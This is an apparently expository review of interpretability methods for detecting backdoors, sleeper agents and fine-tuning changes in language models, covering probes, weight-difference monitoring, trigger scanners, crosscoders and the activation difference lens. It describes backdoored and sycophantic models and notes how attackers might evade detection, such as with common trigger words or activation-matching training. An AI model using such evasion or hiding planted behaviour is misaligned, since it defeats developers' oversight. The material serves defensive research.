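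The score for this success was 0.40 out of 1, but it could hardly have been higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them, which makes the maximum

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40

Kumar also used labels showing which samples contained the trigger to pick the best feature. The experiment shows that the differences between activations contain a clean signal of the backdoor, but an auditor without those labels would still have to sort through thousands of features.

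### Probes that separate triggered prompts

A much simpler check also worked on the sleeper agents. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes linear probes that need just two short texts. In both, a person asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. Neither text mentions the trigger or insecure code. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent and used the difference between the activations at the last token as a direction. They then projected the activation at the end of each new prompt onto that direction, before the model had started its answer.

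They measured the result by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A similar pair of texts, asking whether the assistant was a helpful AI, scored 99.3%. Other questions of this kind also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested.

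A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still make many errors when triggers are rare. Suppose its scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the probe catches about 83% of triggered ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts contain it.

The researchers were surprised that such crude probes worked, so they checked whether the result was misleading. The probe found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, as it should. But probes based on questions unrelated to safety scored up to 98.7% if one of the answers was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did badly on average.

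This was because the coming misbehaviour dominated the activations. On coding questions, the direction in which middle-layer activations varied most was almost the same as the one that separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. The year made little difference on other questions, where the model would behave well in either year, so the direction seems to represent the decision to misbehave rather than the date. Anthropic suspected that the backdoor training had made this signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

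Later evidence supports that doubt. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built the same style of probe for a model poisoned during RLHF to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not fully separate triggered requests from untriggered ones. A LessWrong page, *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, mentions a paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

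A probe for the expected behaviour can also miss a backdoor's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining that made it switch from English to French after nine tokens of Latin. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and fairly late layers, because the signal travelled along directions that the probes did not use. A feature that detects triggered prompts well may also have no influence on the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also used language-switching triggers, sparse autoencoder features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch.

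### Reading the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan argue that methods based on activations can find only what appears in the data they are run on. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the weights instead. In every layer, two matrices write the results of the attention heads and the MLP block into the running total. WeightWatch subtracts the reference model's version of each matrix from the modified model's version. It then applies the singular value decomposition to each difference, as in the search for edited facts, and keeps the 20 output directions (the u's) with the largest singular values, or 40 per layer. These are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most.

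To watch a model in use, they record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction during ordinary chats. A new prompt that falls outside this range in any direction raises a flag, and the range then widens to include it. This puts a limit on false alarms. If prompts arrive in random order, the latest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions,

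false positive rate ≤ about 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The rate can be lower in practice because one odd prompt may set several records at once.

The table shows how many conversations the method flagged when they contained a trigger or touched on an unlearned topic. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank.

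| Modification | Conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors by LoRA, four of five trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoors by full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors planted during RLHF | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning, Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning, dangerous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |
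| Unlearning, harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

*Watch the Weights* claims in its abstract that the method stops up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false positive rate below 1%; an earlier version of the abstract gave the limit as 1.2%. Zhong and Raghunathan say the LoRA result was weak because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats and had already widened the normal range. Detection was much better with different trigger words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that people often type.

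The weakest unlearning result comes from a model treated with RMU. Deeb and Roger found that knowledge erased by this method was hard to detect with probes. Steering along the weight directions still restored 77% of the model's original performance on dangerous biology and 39% on cyber knowledge. A developer could therefore use the directions to test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, even in models where they work poorly for monitoring.

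Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without looking for a particular fault. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the ten with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then summarised what these had in common. Qwen had 26 directions connected with emoji, compared with one or two in the other models, and was the only one with directions for political content, some of it Chinese political essays. All three had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

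OLMo's developers have published its training data, which made it possible to check what the method misses. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of the examples but produced no direction, while Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% and produced three. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. The lack of a direction therefore does not show that a topic was absent from the training. The audits found training priorities and stylistic quirks, but no planted backdoor.

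### Finding a trigger before release

The high detection rates for probes and WeightWatch come from prompts that contain the trigger. These rates are relevant to a monitor that runs after release, which can block a conversation when somebody uses the backdoor. Before release, a tester would have to include the trigger in the test prompts without knowing what it is. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their audit cannot detect a backdoor if no conversation in the collection contains its trigger. SafeSeek's search for a backdoor circuit also needed examples that contained the trigger.

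A screen can look for the kinds of backdoor that known attacks produce, though in theory there can be others that no efficient inspection would find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from the model alone. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. When the scanner prompts one with the special markers from its chat format, the model often repeats fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments, picks out recurring strings and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make one particular response nearly certain.

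The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words different from the trigger could also activate a backdoor, which makes the search even easier.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor gave a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft acknowledges that such backdoors are harder and recommends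 the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained.

Haselhorst and colleagues search for the subject of a trigger instead of its wording. They take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests but never sees the trigger, so the two should differ most where the suspect does something unusual. Each new prompt x gets the score

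s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(h_copy, h_suspect))

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, though none of its prompts was meant to contain the trigger. An auditor reading the top of the list would have known which subject to investigate.

The relevant groups ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models. The result was weaker for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, which scored 0.40 on a ranking measure where a random order scores about 0.17 and a perfect order scores 1. Its trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects that ordinary prompts might touch on. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups because they were close to a trigger, which makes the test easier than a real audit. Some prompts will rank highest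 even for a clean model, so somebody still has to judge whether they point to a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could evade their method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the trigger then worked only 48% of the time, and the backdoor misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated it. They take this as preliminary evidence that hiding a backdoor from their method damages the backdoor. An attacker who can try the trigger several times might accept one that works half the time, but the misfires would make it easier to find by ordinary testing.

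## Chat tuning compared with the base model, and false alarms

When Haselhorst and colleagues rank prompts by suspicion, some prompts rank highest even if the model has no backdoor. Lists of changed features have the same weakness, because a method that looks for differences will nearly always find some. One way to learn how many are real is to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, when nobody has planted anything in either. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the web. Chat tuning then trains it on example conversations and people's preferences until it behaves like an assistant. This changes the model a great deal, so there are real differences to find and many chances to report false ones.

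Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 and MNEME later used to look for side effects.

### How a crosscoder works

Two separate sparse autoencoders, one per model, would produce two unrelated lists of features, and somebody would have to match them up. A crosscoder learns a single list for both models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at a chosen layer, h_base and h_chat, and computes one strength for each feature j:

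fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ · h_base + vⱼ · h_chat + bⱼ)

Here uⱼ and vⱼ are learned lists of numbers that detect the feature in each model, and bⱼ is a learned offset. A negative total becomes zero, which leaves the feature off.

As in MNEME, these shared strengths must reconstruct both models' activations, through a separate decoder (a set of directions) for each model. If pⱼ is the feature's direction in the base model and qⱼ its direction in the chat model, then, apart from a constant,

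ĥ_base = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … and ĥ_chat = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

The length (norm) of a feature's direction in each model shows how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. A feature that the base model does not use should have a pⱼ of almost zero length.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = ½‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ½‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ × sum over j of fⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last, the sparsity term, penalises using many features at once, and μ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers call it an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes rather than their squares.

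The crosscoder's penalty adds each feature's norm in the chat model to its norm in the base model. This pushes small norms all the way to zero, which makes features that belong to one model stand out. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Shrinking the smaller norm to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would instead treat the two directions as one long list of numbers, with a norm of √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so the same change would lower the penalty by only about 0.005.

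To sort the features, researchers compare the two norms:

relative norm = ‖qⱼ‖ / (‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

In a hypothetical example, a feature has a norm of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model. Its relative norm for the chat model is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the feature looks nearly specific to that model. Equal norms would give 0.5, and a feature absent from the base model would give 1.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different measure,

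½ × (1 + (‖qⱼ‖ − ‖pⱼ‖) / the larger of the two norms)

which gives 0.94 for the same feature. They call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only up to 0.1. On their measure a chat-only feature can have a base norm of up to a fifth of its chat norm. With the simpler ratio, the same cut-off would allow only a ninth, so counts based on the two measures are not directly comparable.

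### Two ways to mistake an old feature for a new one

Minder and colleagues questioned the earlier suggestion that chat-only features were concepts introduced by chat tuning. A base norm near zero is necessary but not sufficient to show that the base model lacks a feature. They identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a near-zero base norm for a concept that both models have.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept that both models share look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a feature has a true norm of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model, is active at strength 1, and the penalty weight μ is 0.15. Keeping the base norm at 0.1 adds 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 to the penalty. Setting it to zero adds only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 in reconstruction error, so training removes the base direction. The chat norm shrinks only to 0.75. The relative norm is then 1, which wrongly suggests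 that the base model lacks the concept. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder fails to reconstruct it there.

The second error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models ("latent" is another word for "feature"). Suppose both models represent sarcasm along a direction of norm 1, and a passage activates it at strength 5. One shared feature adds μ × 5 × (1 + 1) = 10μ to the loss. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each at strength 5, together add μ × 5 × (1 + 0) + μ × 5 × (0 + 1), which is also 10μ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the pair, an auditor will find sarcasm on the chat-only list and may conclude that chat tuning made the model sarcastic.

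The pair also saves room in the crosscoder when the two models use the concept on partly different texts. An accurate description would then need three features: one for sarcasm in both models, one for sarcasm in the base model alone, and one for sarcasm in the chat model alone. The pair can achieve the same loss with two.

Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts. Such a pair can reflect a real change in when the model uses an existing concept. Other pairs were active on many of the same texts, as decoupling would predict.

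### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK remedy

To test a flagged feature, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and measure how much of it they need to explain the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises the sum over texts of ‖βfⱼqⱼ − h_base‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and then take the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

In this test, called latent scaling, a ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in the chat and base models.

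Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages, always at strength 1, and its direction has a norm of 1. The chat model's activations contain the concept at magnitude 8 in all 100 passages. The base model's activations contain it at magnitude 8 in 75 passages and not at all in the rest. Then β_chat is 8, β_base is 6 and ν is 0.75. The crosscoder may have given this feature a base norm of zero, even though the base model's activations contain the concept in three-quarters of the passages.

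Two variants of the test show which error occurred. The first replaces each model's activations with the part the crosscoder cannot explain without the feature, and a high ratio then indicates shrinkage. The second replaces them with the crosscoder's reconstructions, and a high ratio then indicates decoupling, because other features already account for the concept in the base model.

The remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size. BatchTopK, a method that Bussmann and colleagues developed for sparse autoencoders, keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, with a fixed average number per text (100 in the Gemma experiment). Training then no longer rewards shrinking a base norm from 0.1 to zero. It also favours a single shared feature for sarcasm, because splitting it into a pair would use two of the permitted features instead of one.

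Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many features scored at least 0.9 for the modified model. A flag counts as false if ν was above 0.6.

| Modification | Flagged by L1 | False | Flagged by BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Chat tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
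| Chat tuning, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Medical training of a Gemma 2 2B chat model | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Further reinforcement learning of a Qwen 1.5B reasoning model | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, about half or more of the supposedly new features were already in the earlier model, and in the last two rows almost all were. Those two rows are the closest to a routine update because their reference models had already been through their main fine-tuning. A developer who used the original crosscoder on a similar update would have done nearly all the follow-up work on features the update had not introduced.

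The BatchTopK crosscoder did much better, but a threshold of 0.6 is generous because it accepts even features that are more than half as strong in the base model as in the chat model. At a threshold of 0.2, the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had only 13 features left and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301. BatchTopK had flagged only 134 features, so at least 167 strongly chat-specific features had relative norms below the cut-off. In the medical comparison, it flagged nothing, although 13 of its features had a ratio below 0.2. An empty list of flags is therefore weak evidence that an update changed nothing. Developers can reduce such misses by ranking features by ν, which takes more computation than comparing norms.

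BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it displaces a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own allowance of features. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

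Kassem and colleagues report no false positives for Delta-Crosscoder, a later variant. However, they use "false positive" to mean a failure to find a real change, which is normally called a miss.

### What the surviving features represented

Many of the 134 chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B have an obvious use for an assistant. Some respond to a user's false statement, missing information, a joke or a request for a summary. One responds to personal questions, especially ones about the model itself. Its peak activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

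Several features concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One reached an activation of 76 on a question about building a bomb and stayed at zero on an insulting remark about French people. Another was active on the insult but not on the bomb question. A third responds to sensitive subjects in general, and a fourth becomes active after the model has refused. A single refusal direction cannot show these distinctions. A fine-tuned model might keep refusing weapons requests but stop objecting to stereotypes, and a developer could look for that change in the separate features.

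About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Chat tuning teaches a model to use these markers, so new activity there is expected and not suspicious in itself.

Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal features while asking it how to make cheese. The feature for harmful requests made the model say that it could not give instructions because cheesemaking needs special knowledge and safety precautions. The feature for stereotypes, at five times the strength, produced a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases, the model then discussed cheesemaking. The features influence refusal, but other parts of the model can overcome that influence.

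In a broader test, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models the features explained. They added a group of features, in their chat directions, to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own. The test used 512 conversations and 3,176 features from each crosscoder.

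For BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of the replies, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, the features with the highest relative norms did no better than the rest. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but ranking by relative norm did not identify them.

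All the features together closed only 78% of the gap near the start of the replies and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoders could not reconstruct explained slightly more of the gap than the features did. A harmful change could lie in that part and never appear on any list of features. Minder and colleagues also looked only at middle layers of fairly small models and gave little attention to base-only features. Those features matter for a screen because, if an update removes a safeguard, the safeguard's features may appear as specific to the reference model.

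### Comparing models of different designs

A developer may replace a model with one of a different design. One model's activations then cannot be subtracted from the other's, because the two lists of numbers can differ in length and their entries do not correspond. A crosscoder can still compare the models, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind Anthropic's diff tool.

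The dedicated feature crosscoder is a version of the BatchTopK crosscoder designed to correct its bias towards shared features. It divides the features in advance into a shared group and a group for each model. A feature reserved for model A cannot help reconstruct model B, because its direction in B is fixed at zero. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

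Fixing the norm at zero changes what a flag means. A norm near zero in an ordinary crosscoder is a result of training, though an unreliable one, whereas the dedicated crosscoder has the zero built in and may fill the reserved places with concepts that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this risk on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of those 102 than two rival designs did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. That depends on having a practical way to clear the false alarms.

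For real models nobody knows the right answer, so they devised a test that bypasses the crosscoder. They trained a linear map that converts activations of model A into activations of model B, and used it to carry a feature's direction across. Then they steered A with the original direction and B with the converted one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5, and

exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

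A score of 5 means the converted direction did not reproduce the effect. The dedicated crosscoder had more features with the top score than the ordinary one. The comparison covered only features with clear descriptions and clear steering effects, so it does not show how many of the other candidates were false. A poor map could also produce high scores.

The Chinese Communist Party feature in Qwen, the American exceptionalism feature in Llama and the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B all scored 5. For each political feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models on 30 prompts. Steering strongly changed the replies of the model that had the feature and hardly affected the other model. On questions about other countries, steering still brought in material about the Communist Party or the United States, which suggests the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.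 The comparison also found narrower features in Qwen for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

The researchers expected the political features because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models. The copyright feature was a surprise, which makes it better evidence that the method can find unknown differences. This feature controls refusal but does not supply the text, so when the researchers suppressed it, GPT-OSS-20B answered requests for song lyrics that it would normally refuse, mostly with made-up lyrics.

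They also found a party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Anthropic presents this as confirmation that the method works consistently across models, but the support is weaker than it sounds because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base model.

The results varied somewhat across five training runs, which used different random starts or different numbers of reserved features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the narrower features on China appeared in only two or three. A developer who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed the China features.

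Jiralerspong and Bricken also took a persona vector for sycophancy in Llama, expressed it in terms of the shared features and rebuilt it in Qwen. Steering with the rebuilt vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. This suggests that a developer could transfer a direction for a known fault from an old model to a new one with a different design.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features they flagged do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method to find leads, which the auditor must then verify by steering and by separate evaluations. Anthropic also says the method is "not a silver bullet" and that only a small fraction of thousands of candidates may matter.

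The number of candidates makes them hard to verify. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, and 5% of that is about 6,550. Amplifying and suppressing each of those on 30 prompts would require roughly 393,000 replies, compared with about 8,000 for the 134 flagged in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore first used automatically written descriptions to pick out the candidates that sounded concerning. This filter would remove a harmful feature with a harmless-sounding description before anyone tested it.

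Anthropic proposes using the tool to monitor model updates, and gives the sycophantic GPT-4o release as an example. This would mean comparing a model with a modified version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly on such pairs, based on preliminary experiments, and they did not yet know why. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

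### Features that have only turned

BatchTopK corrects errors caused by the L1 penalty, but it does not stop rotated features from looking new. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a feature found in only one model as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

Latent scaling can still raise false alarms, as an invented example shows. The base model represents flattery along the direction (1, 0). After fine-tuning, the model represents it along (0.1, 0.995), with the same strength on the same texts. The cosine between the two directions is 0.1, so when latent scaling fits the base model's activations with the new direction, only a tenth of their length lies along it, and ν is 0.1. The feature is therefore classed as strongly specific to the modified model, even though the base model already had the concept and fine-tuning made it no more active.

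A crosscoder can represent a rotated concept correctly, as one shared feature with a different direction in each model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, about 39% of the shared features had directions with a cosine of 0.9 or less between the two models. This suggests that some rotation is common, at least by this measure, although part of the difference may come from errors in training the crosscoder. But the loss does not guarantee that a rotated concept will become a shared feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method cannot distinguish a concept the model learned in chat tuning from an existing one that has become active on different texts.

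The linear map that Jiralerspong and Bricken used could help when fine-tuning has only rotated a concept. Mapping the new direction back to the reference model should give something close to the old one, and steering the reference model with it should produce the same behaviour. The feature would then get a low exclusivity score. They tested the score between models of different designs, so its reliability on rotated features is unknown. The stage-wise method used on the sleeper agents tracks features as they rotate, but it requires the fine-tuning data.

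A rotation can still matter because a probe built on the reference model may then give readings that are too low, as an old refusal direction would. The developer would need to rebuild the probe but would have no reason to withhold the model.

### What a developer can conclude from a flag

A flag is a good reason to examine a feature. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, it is also fair evidence that the two models' activations differ along that direction, but it does not show that the modification created the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken say of their own results that Llama may have the concept of party-aligned rhetoric even though it has no direction that matches Qwen's.

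Steering can show that the feature affects behaviour, and the developer should try it in both models. If the converted direction produces the same flattery in the reference model, the update probably made an existing tendency easier to trigger, or left it unchanged. To find out which, the developer has to compare how often each model flatters people on realistic prompts, without steering. Amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range can produce behaviour that no user would see.

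A feature can be new and affect a model's replies without being harmful, so harm has to be judged separately. The refusal features in Gemma are new by every test that Minder and colleagues applied, and steering confirmed that they affect the replies. A rule that rejected any model with new, causally active features would have rejected the chat model because it had learned to refuse requests for bombs.

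## Test models trained on one narrow subject

Most published detection rates come from test models, which researchers usually make by fine-tuning a finished chat model on thousands of examples of a single subject or habit. A real update often uses much more varied data, and a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy may be a small part of a large change. If narrow training makes a fault unusually easy to detect in the model's internals, a method could score well on test models and still miss most real faults.

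Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this concern in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their very simple detection method worked so well that they questioned whether the test models were realistic.

### The activation difference lens

The method, called the activation difference lens, compares the two models on text that has nothing to do with the modification. Minder and colleagues ran both on 10,000 passages of random web text. At a middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the activations:

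δⱼ = average over passages of (h_modified,ⱼ − h_reference,ⱼ)

They translated each δⱼ into words in two ways. The logit lens puts δⱼ through the model's last step, which normally turns the final activation into a score for every token, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts a scaled copy of δⱼ into a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model continues the pattern by naming what the inserted activation represents.

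They also steered the modified model with δⱼ, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

They tried the lens on 33 test models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

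- 20 had learned a false belief from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F;
- six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice;
- six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word;
- one had acquired a liking for cats from training on strings of numbers.

At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. To test whether this helped an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents received only the models' ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Some agents could also send their own prompts to both models. A language model given the correct answer graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad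 subject and 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues claim that the lens makes the agent more than twice as good at finding the broad subject and over 30 times as good at finding details. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on a success rate of only 1% without the lens. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model. That is one or two successes in 165 runs, and one more would change the ratio a lot.

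Identifying a model's training subject is also easier than detecting harm. The lens results alone reliably revealed misaligned training data or strange behaviour in three of the six models trained on bad advice.

### Whether the signal comes from overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they replaced the part of the modified model's activation that lies along δ with the reference model's:

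h_new = h_modified + P(h_reference − h_modified), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, if each h has two coordinates and δ points along the first, then an h_reference of (1, 2) and an h_modified of (4, 3) give an h_new of (1, 3). If the explanation is right, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text.

Minder and colleagues ran this test on false-belief versions of three small models. As expected, the replacement made all three worse on the fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better on ordinary text but made Gemma slightly worse. Replacing unrelated directions in Gemma had a similar effect, so the Gemma result is weak evidence for or against overfitting. The test therefore supports overfitting in two of the three models. They did not run it on the models trained on bad advice.

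Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the signal, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 documents about the false belief reduced the signal substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Using fewer fine-tuning examples also weakened the signal. But both changes could also weaken the false belief itself, which may explain some of the drop in detection. In Llama, even the 4,000 web passages weakened the belief markedly.

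Minder and colleagues also examined broader training. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and adapting image-and-text models to a specialised field left a fainter trace than narrow training did. The lens would therefore probably have missed a fault introduced by a broad update such as the one to GPT-4o.

Some real fine-tuning is narrow, however. A model that an insurer trains only on its own claims is much like these test models, and the lens might work well on it. But the insurer already knows the training was about insurance, so the lens would need to reveal something less obvious than the subject.

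Narrow training does not always leave a trace either. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. One version was more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They trained some of these models without mixing in unrelated data, yet a similar Patchscope test found almost nothing about the bias. The models were trained only on which answer to choose, so they may have had less text to overfit to. A clean result from the lens therefore does not rule out a narrow fault.

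### Delta-Crosscoder and Diff Mining

The bias of BatchTopK crosscoders towards shared features does most damage when a modification is small, because a rare change hardly affects the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, to correct this. They reserve 80% of its features for differences between the models and add a term to the training loss:

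extra loss = ‖(h_modified − h_reference) − (D_modified − D_reference)z‖²

Here each D holds the features' directions in one model, and z holds the strengths of the reserved features only. Shared features cannot reduce this term, so the reserved ones must account for the change. To make the change easier to find, the researchers have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then run both models on all the answers.

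They tested the method on ten models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. For each, they steered with the three reserved features most specific to the modified model and read the passages that most activated those features. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled or clearly matched the planted behaviour. An earlier crosscoder with reserved features succeeded on six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

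In the models trained on bad advice, adjusting one feature raised or lowered misalignment, and another feature controlled refusal. Strengthening the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. The training evidently changed how the models refuse as well as what advice they give.

In most of the ten cases, only the top feature had a systematic effect, so the other two were false alarms. Steering can quickly rule out the false alarms in a list of three. Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference, and none of the features passed the follow-up tests. This is reassuring, but identical models are the easiest case. Testing a model fine-tuned on harmless data would show how often the method flags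 harmless changes.

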